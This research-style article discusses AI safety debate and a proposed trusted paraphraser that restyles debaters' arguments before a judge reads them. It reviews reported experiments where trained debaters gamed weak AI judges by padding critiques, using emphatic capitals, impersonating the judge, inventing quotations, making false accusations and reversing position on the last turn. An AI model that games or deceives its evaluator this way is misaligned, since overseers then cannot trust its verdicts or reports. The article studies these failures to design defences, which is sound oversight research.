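# Trusted paraphrasing of AI debaters' arguments before judging

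## AI debate and the proposal to rewrite both sides' arguments

AI safety debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for different answers to the same question. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks an answer, and the debater who argued for that answer earns a reward. Trusted paraphrasing is a proposed addition in which a separate model, the paraphraser, rewrites every turn in one neutral style before the judge reads it, so that the verdict cannot depend on tone, confidence or fluency.

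Debate addresses a weakness in a common way of training language models, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers that rate well. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Writeup*, an account of debate experiments that OpenAI ran with human debaters in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compared this kind of training to paying a physicist according to how good their answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and wrong answers. Debate adds a second physicist, who is paid for exposing flaws in the first one's answers.

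### The game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two agents debate a question before a human judge. Both agents see the question and state an answer, which can be the same for both. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the whole debate and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose the agent that made the most useful true statement. Because one agent's gain is the other's loss, each tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The debates are meant for training, and once the agents have learned to play, a user can ask for an answer without a debate.

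"AI safety via debate" uses a running example in which two agents debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge had not thought about passports at the start. The judge also doesn't have to hear every argument about beaches and flights, because each agent raises the point most likely to defeat the other's case.

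Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. In the analogy, a fast checking procedure H replaces the judge. If H answers a question q alone, it can solve only the easy problems in the class P. If one agent may offer a supporting statement x, the answer is yes when some x makes H(q, x) true, which gives the class NP. If an opponent may then reply with y, the first agent wins only if some x makes H(q, x, y) true for every possible y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds a quantifier. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate with perfect play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

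For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are up to some huge limit. She also says how many are in the lower half of that range, which implies a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob picks a half he says is wrong, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

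The theorem lets its user choose H, but no one can choose a human reader's habits. The scheme therefore depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they said that only experiments could show where it holds. In their first test, the judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, an honest agent and a lying agent both saw the whole image and took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance. The honest agent won 88.9% of the time. That is a large gain, but the agents could only choose pixels, so they couldn't use tone to sway the judge or lie about what a pixel showed.

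Debates in natural language have had more mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% after it. Weaker AI judges made no comparable gain in most settings, and some became less accurate.

### Where style comes in

Debaters are rewarded only for winning the judge's verdict, and a judge can be persuaded by things other than evidence. Irving and colleagues raised this worry under the heading "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They hoped that in a well-played game "convincing" would come to mean subtle arguments and counterpoints instead of "misleading salesmanship", but they also described how this could fail. Suppose Bob makes one emotionally powerful point and one duller point, and Alice shows that the duller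 one was misleading. Under their rules Bob should lose, yet the judge may still believe the powerful point.

In their design, the agents choose what to argue for, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Most later experiments assign the sides. Carro and colleagues, for instance, gave one debater the true statement and the other the false one, so in every debate one side tries to persuade the judge of the wrong answer.

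How much this matters depends on the judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as an amplifier: the debaters' help improves a judge who corrects a bias once someone points it out, but worsens one who enjoys having the bias confirmed. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, made a related distinction in a sketch of how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. Judges' random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones do not. The sketch's example of a systematic mistake is a judge falling for claims that play on human biases or emotions, which a debater that discovers it can use in every debate.

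In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI-written debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as padding or needless jargon. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. One of the tricks was to include a logical fallacy, which a faithful paraphraser would have to keep.

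Debaters can also find tricks on their own. In early training runs at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a debater learned to open its case for the wrong answer by granting that the right one might look correct at first glance, an opening the judge model favored. Training the judge in parallel stopped this. Even so, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, who trained debaters against a weaker AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), think that judge hacking, or learning to win through the judge's errors, is probably the default result unless something restrains the debaters. They limited each critique to 150 words, which worked but also kept the critic from explaining itself fully, and they asked for less restrictive measures. Paraphrasing is a candidate because it leaves the debater free to make any argument and removes only the debater's own wording.

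### The protocol

With a paraphraser in place, each turn passes through five steps.

1. The debater writes its turn as it would in any debate.
2. A program marks the protected spans: the formulas, code fragments, numbers and quotations that the paraphraser must copy unchanged.
3. The paraphraser receives the marked turn together with the house style, a fixed set of rules for tone, sentence form, length and the wording of confidence, and writes the turn afresh under those rules.
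4. A checker, which may be a program, a model or a person, compares the rewrite with the original. If a protected span has changed or a claim has gone missing, the paraphraser tries again.
5. The judge reads the rewrite and never the original. The verdict decides the reward of the debater that wrote the original.

The last step makes the protocol useful in training because debaters get no reward for flourishes that never reach the judge, so training doesn't reinforce them. Debaters can still be rewarded for anything that does get through, including their choice of which facts to mention or omit.

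Anthropic's debaters argued about stories that the judge could not read, and they had to put every quotation from the story between tags. A program then searched the story for the exact words and relabelled each quotation as verified or unverified. The judge was told to trust only the verified ones. A paraphrasing protocol could use the same tags to mark text that the paraphraser should not change.

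A "trusted" model is one that its overseers believe is not working against them, usually because it is weaker or because they have tested it more. The term is used in safety research that plans for AI systems that might work against the people who run them. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* uses it this way, setting strong, untrusted debaters before a "weaker, trusted judge". UK AISI described how developers could justify trusting a model that stands in for a human judge. Because the model does not need superhuman ability, they might be able to show through tests of deception and strategic reasoning that it is unable to scheme. UK AISI left open whether that argument would hold for more capable judge models. A trusted paraphraser can still make mistakes, such as misreading a proof.

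### Choices within the protocol

The obvious paraphraser is a weaker trusted model, but it will often have to restate arguments it can only partly follow, because debate is meant for questions on which the debaters have more knowledge than their overseers. A third-party model, such as one from another company, could be as strong as the debaters and is less likely to share their quirks, but the overseers would then depend on someone else's training and tests.

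The judge could also do the rewriting. This removes the need for a separate rewriting model, but the judge would have to read the original arguments and would see the style that the protocol is meant to hide. Using a fresh copy of the model to judge the rewritten arguments would avoid this. Every turn would still be in the judge's own style, though, and model judges tend to favour text they wrote themselves. This bias should cancel out if both sides' rewrites match the judge's style equally, but it may not if one side's argument was easier to restate.

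Another choice is whether the opposing debater sees the original argument or only the rewrite. A debater that sees only the rewrite argues about the same text as the judge, which keeps the exchange coherent, but it may use its turn to attack a mistake that the paraphraser made. Seeing the original lets a debater hold its opponent to the exact words. In the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran, one question concerned an iceberg with an air bubble inside. The dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean ice and air together in one step of the argument and the ice alone in another, and the conclusion depended on the switch. If a paraphraser changed the phrase to "the ice", it would settle the point in dispute, and only an opponent that could see the original would notice.

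Debate researchers have considered showing the opponent more than the judge. Barnes and colleagues drafted, but had not tested, a set of rules that let debaters write notes on what they meant, which only the two debaters would read. Anthropic's debaters, by contrast, never saw each other's arguments. For paraphrasing, it is probably best to give the opponent both the original argument and the paraphrase, although this means more reading, and replies may quote words the judge has never seen.

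The paraphraser can rewrite the debaters' turns one at a time or in pairs. Rewriting them singly suits a debate in which the sides alternate, and it keeps one side's wording out of the other's. But the same degree of doubt might come out as "probably" for one side and "possibly" for the other. Rewriting two turns together lets the paraphraser use the same scale of confidence for both and make them similar in length. However, it may also lead the paraphraser to compare the arguments, and perhaps to soften a disagreement that the judge needed to see sharply. Pairs work best when both debaters write at the same time, as in the experiments of Carro and colleagues.

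### One turn, rewritten well and badly

An invented example makes the difficulty concrete. The question is whether a town can reopen a footbridge this winter, and Side A says that it can:

> Anyone who had bothered to open the inspection file would not be asking. Corrosion has probably eaten no more than 4% of the main cable, and the inspectors called the deck "sound under normal foot traffic". The bridge can reopen this winter unless the river rises above the lower anchor.

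The turn contains a sneer, a hedge ("probably"), a number, a verbatim quotation and an exception. Suppose the house style puts the conclusion first with its conditions, gives one ground per sentence, and bans remarks about the other side. A good rewrite would be:

> Side A argues that the bridge can reopen this winter unless the river rises above the lower anchor. Corrosion has probably removed no more than 4% of the main cable. The inspectors called the deck "sound under normal foot traffic".

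A bad one looks almost the same:

> Side A argues that the bridge can reopen this winter. Corrosion has removed no more than 4% of the main cable. The inspectors called the deck "sound under normal foot traffic".

The bad rewrite is shorter and arguably reads better. It keeps the number and the quotation intact, so a program that compared only the protected spans would accept it. But it makes two of Side A's claims stronger. Side A originally claimed that the bridge can reopen unless the river rises, and now claims simply that it can reopen. The new claim implies the original but not the reverse, so to catch the change, a checker has to test whether the original implies the rewrite.

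The bad rewrite can hurt either side. If the forecast is for high water, the opponent only has to mention the river, and the judge will wrongly think Side A overlooked it. If nobody mentions the river, Side A benefits because the judge mistakes an estimate for a measurement. Irving and colleagues had suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only where it was overconfident. Under that rule, the bad rewrite exposes Side A to attack by making a point it stated with appropriate confidence look overconfident.

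Removing the sneer may also remove useful information. The sneer implies that the other side has not read the inspection file, which might matter to the judge if it is true. To press the accusation, a debater would have to state it as a claim, for instance that the opponent's corrosion figure appears nowhere in the file. The paraphraser would then have to keep it.

### Whether anyone has tried it

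Trusted paraphrasing of debate turns does not appear to have a founding paper, and no published experiment runs the whole protocol on debates with known answers. The most closely related work has other aims. *Reading the Room* (2026), which studies how language models pick up a community's norms, includes a prompt that tells a model to edit a debate response until it follows a given rule, while keeping the format of the final answer. This closely resembles the third step of the protocol, but the experiment tests whether a newcomer can work out a hidden convention, not whether editing makes judging fairer. Liu and colleagues, who provide very direct evidence that rhetoric moves human judges, proposed giving judges checklists and explicit criteria, like those legal scholars have recommended for courtrooms, instead of changing the text.

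The case for or against the protocol therefore has to draw on theory, debate experiments that vary the rhetoric, experiments that restyle single answers before a model grades them, and measurements of how rewriting affects meaning. Field studies of court interpreters, blind review and editorial house styles add evidence from settings where people already reword what someone said or wrote, or hide the author's identity, before a judge evaluates it.

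## Theory: what a paraphraser between debater and judge can and cannot do

When a debater writes a turn x, the paraphraser P rewrites it, and the judge reads P(x) instead of x. This changes what the judge sees of any given turn and, over the course of training, which turns the debaters write. These two effects can oppose each other, so it helps to analyze them separately.

### Rewriting a fixed turn

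Information theory limits what rewriting can do for a turn that the debater has already written. Let Y be the correct answer, and let I(A; Y), the mutual information, measure how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about Y. The data-processing inequality is then

I(P(x); Y) ≤ I(x; Y).

The rewrite cannot carry more information about the correct answer than the original turn did, provided the paraphraser works from that turn alone. A paraphraser that knew the subject could correct a debater's arithmetic and so give the judge information that the turn did not contain. But it would then be taking part in the debate by helping the debater who made the mistake.

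*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies the same inequality to groups of identical models that revise their answers over several rounds. Without new outside input, their joint information about the evidence stays the same or falls on average. Information is lost when a step turns different inputs into the same output, as a summary does. A paraphraser does this on purpose, since it should produce the same text from a sneering turn and a polite one with the same content. The judge loses no information about the truth if the sneer was unrelated to it.

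A judge who made the best possible use of every word would never gain from a paraphraser, because such a judge would already give tone the weight it deserves, which might be none.

Economists have reached a similar result for strategic speakers. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) compares free conversation with conversation through a trusted mediator, when a sender knows the facts and a rational receiver must act on what the sender says. If the receiver has only two actions to choose from, the mediator cannot raise the best payoff that either party can reach in equilibrium, but with three actions it sometimes can. This is discouraging because most debates end in a choice between two answers, although the model has one sender and debate has two opponents. Arieli and colleagues remark that even with two senders a mediator cannot make everyone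 better off. No change can do that in a zero-sum debate, since one debater's gain is the other's loss, so the remark leaves open whether the judge alone could gain.

A mediator can also leave the receiver worse informed. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (2023) gives an example in which the sender would reveal everything when talking directly to the receiver, but the sender's preferred mediation reveals less. By contrast, *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) cites a laboratory experiment by Blume, Lai and Lim in which mediation made senders reveal more and left receivers better off.

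A paraphraser can help because real judges are not ideal. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a measure of how much an input helps a particular model on a particular case. The measure is negative when the model would have done better by ignoring the input. Tone is such an input for a judge who believes the more confident speaker, and a paraphraser keeps the judge from using it.

Rewriting might also help a judge who cannot follow the original. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined information relative to what a reader is able to do with it. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the reader can apply. The usable information in X about Y is

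I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V is the smallest average prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, that any rule in V achieves without X and then with it. Their example is an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computing power could recover everything in it, but an ordinary reader can predict almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. Decryption creates usable information, although it adds none in the older sense.

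A plain rewrite could make a dense technical turn easier for a lay judge to understand. But paraphrasing has no exact rule to follow, so the paraphraser has to understand what it is restating, and a weaker model may not.

### How much garbling is too much

Invented numbers show how the benefit and the damage trade off. Suppose style decides 20% of verdicts. Style has nothing to do with the truth in this example, so those verdicts are right half the time. Content decides the other 80%, and the judge gets 85% of them right. Overall accuracy is

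0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.85 = 78%.

Now add a paraphraser that cuts the share decided by style to 5%. If it did no damage, accuracy would rise to about 83%. But suppose that in 10% of the debates that turn on content it garbles the decisive point, so that the judge can only guess. Accuracy becomes

0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × (0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.50) ≈ 80%.

| Paraphraser | Verdicts decided by style | Decisive points garbled | Accuracy on garbled points | Overall accuracy |
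|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | none | n/a | 78.0% |
| Perfect fidelity | 5% | none | n/a | 83.3% |
| Some garbling | 5% | 10% | 50% | 79.9% |
| Near break-even | 5% | 16% | 50% | 77.9% |
| Garbling that hurts the true side | 5% | 10% | 30% | 78.0% |

The paraphraser breaks even when it garbles about 16% of points. In general, the break-even share is (s − s′) / (1 − s′), where s is the share of verdicts that style decides without a paraphraser and s′ is the share with one. This assumes that the judge guesses at random on garbled points. The break-even share depends on how strongly style swayed the judge to begin with, not on the judge's skill at assessing content. If style decided only 10% of verdicts and the paraphraser halved that, the break-even share would fall to about 5%, and a fairly careful paraphraser could still do net harm.

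The last row of the table drops the assumption that garbling is neutral. Garbling may favor the false side, because a true case may depend on an exact condition or a careful qualification, and a false case may benefit from vagueness. If the judge gets only 30% of the garbled debates right, garbling one decisive point in ten is enough to eliminate the gain.

The paraphraser's benefit also depends on whether style is related to the truth. If debaters with the better case write more clearly, so that verdicts based on style are right 60% of the time, a paraphraser with a 10% garbling rate raises accuracy from 80.0% to 80.4%. If style favours the false side, so that those verdicts are right 40% of the time, the same paraphraser raises accuracy from 76.0% to 79.4%.

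The 8.6-point shift that rhetorical tricks produced in the experiment by Liu and colleagues gives a rough check on the 20% figure. Suppose a trick decides some share of verdicts outright, and the side using it would have won half of those anyway. The shift is then half of that share, so the share is about 17%. However, some of those tricks would survive a faithful rewrite, so a paraphraser could not recover all of that 17%.

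The garbled share counts whole debates, so it can be much higher than the paraphraser's error rate per turn. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the transcript that a verifier must inspect to reach the right decision, and finds it to be low. This saves the judge time, but it also means that a verdict can depend on very few statements, and an error in one of them does far more harm than an error elsewhere. If each turn of a ten-turn debate has a 2% chance of losing something that the verdict depends on, about 18% of debates will contain at least one such loss, which is past the break-even point in the example. To stay below that point, the paraphraser would have to keep serious errors under about 1.7% per turn, unless the opponent or a checker caught some of them.

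### What debaters learn to write

The data-processing inequality compares x with P(x) for the same x, but training changes x. A debater that is no longer rewarded for flourishes may put more effort into its evidence, so the rewritten debate could be more informative than the debate would have been without the paraphraser.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, worked out a version of this argument. One of their examples is a search engine that ranks websites from their text while the sites' owners adjust the text to rank higher. In the model, each site has a true quality η and an ability to game the system γ. The engine sees a signal x and assigns a rank y = βx + β₀, where β is how strongly the rank responds to the signal. Owners react by producing

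x = η + mβγ,

where m is how easy the signal is to manipulate. The more weight the engine puts on the signal, the more gaming it attracts, and the less the signal reveals about quality.

An engine that keeps updating its rule to fit the latest data might settle at a weight of β = 0.7. Frankel and Kartik proved that a lower weight, say 0.6, gives more accurate rankings. Owners game the data less under the lower weight, which makes the data more trustworthy, so refitting the rule would raise the weight again. The engine can keep the gain in accuracy only if it commits in advance to a weight below the one that best fits the data.

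A paraphraser is a commitment of this kind, because the judge cannot give weight to style it never sees. This is probably the best theoretical argument for the protocol, since it explains how removing part of the signal can leave the judge better informed. It does not support removing the whole signal, because the best weight in the model is lower but still above zero. Frankel and Kartik also treated gaming as pure waste, whereas some of what a debater does to please the judge, such as ordering its points clearly, makes the argument easier to check.

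Training also encourages debaters to exploit the paraphraser's errors. A debater's reward is now J(P(x)), where J is the judge's verdict. This reward is the same whether a turn won because it was right or because the paraphraser misread it in the debater's favour. The errors in the worked example were random, but a debater trained against a fixed paraphraser will drift towards wording that the paraphraser renders in its favour, so the errors will no longer be random. Both debaters have this incentive, but the one with the weaker case has more to gain from being misread.

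Selection can amplify common accidents of rewriting as well as rare ones. Suppose an accident favours a debater in 20% of the rewrites of its argument. In a set of eight independent tries, it will appear at least once about 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). If training reinforces the highest-scoring try in each set, the accident can therefore shape most of the lessons that the debater learns.

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, tested selection without any training. A model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a weaker judge picked the one it rated highest. On programming problems, giving the judge more solutions to choose from raised its approval but lowered the share of chosen solutions that were correct. Adding a critic removed this effect. But on a set of visual puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so choosing among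 many tries does not always favour errors.

It may be possible to predict which errors a model will learn to exploit first in training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with an AI judge as its only source of reward. For each known flaw in the judge, they multiplied how often the model produced answers of the kind that exploit it before training by how often the judge accepted them. In all 12 of the main runs in which the model came to exploit a flaw, the first flaw it exploited had the highest product, but in only six did that flaw also have the highest acceptance rate. If the same holds for paraphrasers, a mild misreading of common phrasing may be more dangerous than a gross misreading of something debaters rarely write.

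Exploitation in those runs occurred only on hard problems, the kind debate is meant for. On such problems, a wrong answer that the judge accepts is often the only answer in its batch to earn any reward. However, the flaws came up so rarely in the model's natural output that Lyu and colleagues had to plant them beforehand, and without planting, the model exploited none within 300 training steps. The paraphraser's errors would not need planting if they affect more than a small fraction of ordinary debate turns, which can be checked against measured distortion rates.

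The opposing debater is the natural check on this, but its complaint must pass through the same paraphraser before reaching the judge. It could quote the original words, since the protocol protects quotations from rewriting, but that would let some of the original style reach the judge. The overseers could also switch between several paraphrasers during training, so that debaters could not reliably exploit any one model's quirks. Kenton and colleagues kept their judge frozen throughout training, and a frozen paraphraser would give debaters a second fixed target.

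### Whether the judge's errors shrink or move

In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, modelled judge error. The judge answers questions drawn from a distribution μ and is wrong on at most a fraction ε of them, but nobody knows which ones. The difficulty is choosing μ, which could describe either the questions people normally meet or the questions that debates bring before the judge when the debaters play well. Irving pointed out that these can be very different, since debaters may concentrate on a strange set of questions that rarely comes up in ordinary life and lies mostly within the fraction the judge gets wrong.

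Suppose, for illustration, that a judge is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions. If the debaters steer half of all debates to questions in that 1%, the judge will decide about half of the debates wrongly, even though its error rate on ordinary questions is still 1%.

Paraphrasing the debaters' arguments changes which questions the judge gets wrong. It prevents some errors caused by misleading tone but introduces others when the paraphraser misstates something. Reducing the share of ordinary questions the judge gets wrong from 5% to 3% would help little if debaters could steer the debate to the remaining 3% just as easily.

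A paraphraser's misreadings may be harder for a debater to exploit than a judge's weakness for confidence. A debater can sound confident on any question, but misreadings are tied to particular wordings and subjects, so the debater would have to steer the argument towards them. Paraphrasing would then be an improvement even if it introduced as many exploitable errors as it removed. But misreadings probably cluster in technical passages, and the questions that call for debate are often technical.

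Irving proposed a rule to make debate tolerate the judge's errors. Alice argues for a statement and Bob argues against it, and Bob may overrule the judge on any set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the distribution. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument holds up under every such set of errors. The same allowance could cover paraphrasing errors, and Alice would then need an argument that doesn't rest entirely on one sentence being paraphrased correctly. Irving said the outcome is less clear when the debaters' computing power is limited, as any real debater's is.

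A reader of the post asked how anyone could measure ε on questions to which nobody knows the answer. Overseers can estimate the paraphraser's part of the error more directly than the judge's, because a checker can compare a rewrite with its original without knowing which side is right. They can also see which questions trained debaters raise. They should test fidelity on turns from debaters who have already trained against the paraphraser, since news articles or essays would be the wrong distribution.

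### Flaws that restyling leaves in place

Some bad arguments do not depend on style. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described what they called obfuscated arguments, a problem they met while running debates on physics questions and could not fix. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater could find, although both knew that the conclusion was wrong.

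Their simplest example concerns a number so large that neither debater can factor it, although a quick test proves that it has prime factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has none below some value X and none above X. One of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing roughly where a factor lies, and knowing that would be a large step toward factoring the number. The honest debater can therefore only reply that there is a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater can also say about a long argument that is sound.

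Every step in an obfuscated argument can be perfectly clear, and almost every step is true. A faithful paraphraser will restate the false step as clearly as the true ones, because it can't identify the false one any more than the debaters can. If the dishonest debater's wording was oddly uneven, restyling might even remove that faint warning sign. A house style that gives one ground per sentence would show the judge how many steps there are, which is useful but does not locate the flaw.

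Paraphrasing can also damage long honest arguments. Barnes and Christiano drew up parts of two honest arguments about physics, each with around 30 steps and less than half of it written out. At the most detailed level, the debaters' largest disagreement was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. A house style that replaced both figures with "almost certainly" would erase that disagreement. Probabilities that debaters state as numbers therefore belong among the protected spans.

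The main theoretical answer to obfuscation is to change the rules of the debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which one debater, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only has to assign each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it disputes, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person can judge what is left. If neither debater can locate the flaw, the estimator can spread its doubt over all the subclaims, and the prover cannot reliably show that any of the estimates is wrong.

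An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim comes out wrong with probability at most ε. In their example, two thirds of published studies support a drug, and ρ is 4 for the claim that most of them do. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem that they have since corrected.

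The condition fits paraphrasers well, though it was not written for them. If rewriting garbles each subclaim with 2% probability, the conclusion about the drug changes at most 8% of the time. For an argument of 30 steps that must all hold, ρ is 30 and the bound is 60%. So a paraphraser does the least harm to arguments with several independent grounds and the most to long chains. Under prover-estimator rules, an honest debater whose only argument is unstable loses even without a paraphraser, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept in exchange for safety.

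A paraphraser is most likely to change the course of a debate when an argument is ambiguous. Barnes and Christiano adopted cross-examination to counter debaters that switch between meanings, as in the iceberg argument. The overseers save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has not seen what followed, so it cannot tailor its answer to the rest of the debate.

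A paraphraser can remove some ambiguity from a debater's argument because it has to choose its own words. Suppose a debater writes, "All the samples did not pass." This could mean that none passed or that some failed. If the paraphraser writes "Some samples failed", and the rules hold the debater to the rewrite, the debater can no longer switch between the two meanings. But the paraphraser may choose the wrong meaning. If the debater meant that some failed and the judge reads "No sample passed", the opponent can win by pointing to a single sample that passed, even though the debater never claimed that none did.

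When a debater's phrase is ambiguous, it is probably safer for the paraphraser to leave it unchanged and flag it, and for the overseers to ask a saved copy of the debater what it meant. The debater then clarifies its own claim, and the opponent can hold it to that answer. This only works if the paraphraser notices the ambiguity, and a weaker model may pick one meaning without seeing the other.

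## Debate experiments: which judge errors a change of style could reach

How much a paraphraser could help depends on how many of a judge's errors come from style. Several research teams that ran debate experiments have read their transcripts and described what misled the judges. None of them paraphrased the debaters' turns, so we can only infer from their descriptions which errors a house style would have prevented.

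### Training debaters against a weak judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In the single-player baseline, a solver wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was correct. In the debate version, a critic responded to the solution before the judge decided, and the same model learned to be both solver and critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, so six votes gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had an answer key, but in these two versions they used it only to measure the results.

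In the baseline, the judge approved more and more solutions, while the solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. A solver rewarded directly from the answer key peaked at 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline's peak and this one. Kenton and colleagues care more about the stability than about the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

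An earlier experiment showed that training debaters could make the judge more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters to argue assigned sides of reading comprehension questions.

A similar experiment with smaller models was less reassuring. In *Research update*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to propose and criticise solutions to mathematics problems, with an 8-billion-parameter judge. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout. But in debates of four turns, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. Wells and colleagues used a single random seed and warned against reading much into the comparison between methods.

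A proposer can improve even as its judge gets worse, because training compares the proposer's attempts with one another. If correct solutions win slightly more votes than wrong ones, the proposer learns to favor them even when the judge rejects most of both. Both teams care mainly about the solution, since they would discard the critique after training. Bad verdicts matter more to overseers who want to use a debate to decide a question.

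### How the debaters won

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of critiques. The judge favoured longer text, so the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. A word limit stopped this, but the critic still tried other tricks. In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues described critiques full of bold type and capital letters, in which the critic demanded that the judge reject the solution because of some "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

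The single-player solver found a different trick, inserting comments in the voice of the judge or a critic, such as "The judge is convinced". About 90% of its solutions contained such impersonation by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. During training, the judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps, and sometimes declared that the problem itself was flawed.

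Other tactics depended on what the critic claimed. Some critiques quibbled over the problem's wording, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex, though this rarely won a majority of the judge's votes. Others pointed out steps the solver had skipped. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words, the critic began to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the question. This easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply improved the verdicts, even though the solver added capitals and accusations of its own.

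In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to condemn every solution, right or wrong. It repeated in harsh, emotive language that the solution was incomplete or fell short of a proof. In the four-turn debates it also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then declare it incorrect in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. Wells and colleagues blamed the rules, which gave the critic the last word and rewarded it only for getting solutions rejected.

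Asking the debaters to behave better did not work. Kenton and colleagues' default prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while a second prompt told it to make the strongest case against the solution. After training, the critic behaved the same way under both prompts. Training would probably also override an instruction to write in a neutral style if an emphatic style won more votes. This is a reason to have a separate model do the rewriting, one that is not rewarded based on the verdict.

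### Word limits as a rival remedy

Word limits are a much simpler remedy than paraphrasing because they don't require a second model, which could misstate an argument. Kenton and colleagues told debaters the limit and penalized them for every word over it. They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words for critiques and found similar peak accuracy with each.

However, a word limit restricts only length. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game, although the solver's accuracy stayed about the same. The limit also leaves less room for explanation, which matters most for subtle errors. For example, a critic may need several sentences to show that a formula in the last step holds only under a condition that an earlier step ruled out.

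Paraphrasing doesn't entirely avoid this problem. If the house style caps the length of each turn, the paraphraser has to choose what to cut, and it is more likely than the debater to cut the sentence that matters most. It would be safer to let the paraphraser cut only repetition and emphasis, and to make debaters do any further shortening themselves. The two remedies could therefore be combined by giving debaters a generous word limit and then paraphrasing what they write.

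Kenton and colleagues also tested something close to a house style. In a single-player run, they told the solver to write its solution as numbered steps, each under a character limit, so that the judge could check one short step at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. They suspect that the format left the model less capacity for the mathematics. A paraphraser would avoid that problem by imposing the format after the solver had finished. But the numbered steps also failed to protect the judge, which suggests that a uniform layout does little against a solver that is training to fool it.

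### Human judges

Liu and colleagues built their debates from four detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each side set out facts from the story, argued its case, and then replied to the other. The researchers kept the opening statements unchanged and regenerated one side's later turns using one of four tricks: padding, jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring. Anchoring organises the later argument around the facts in that side's opening statement. Each participant judged one debate.

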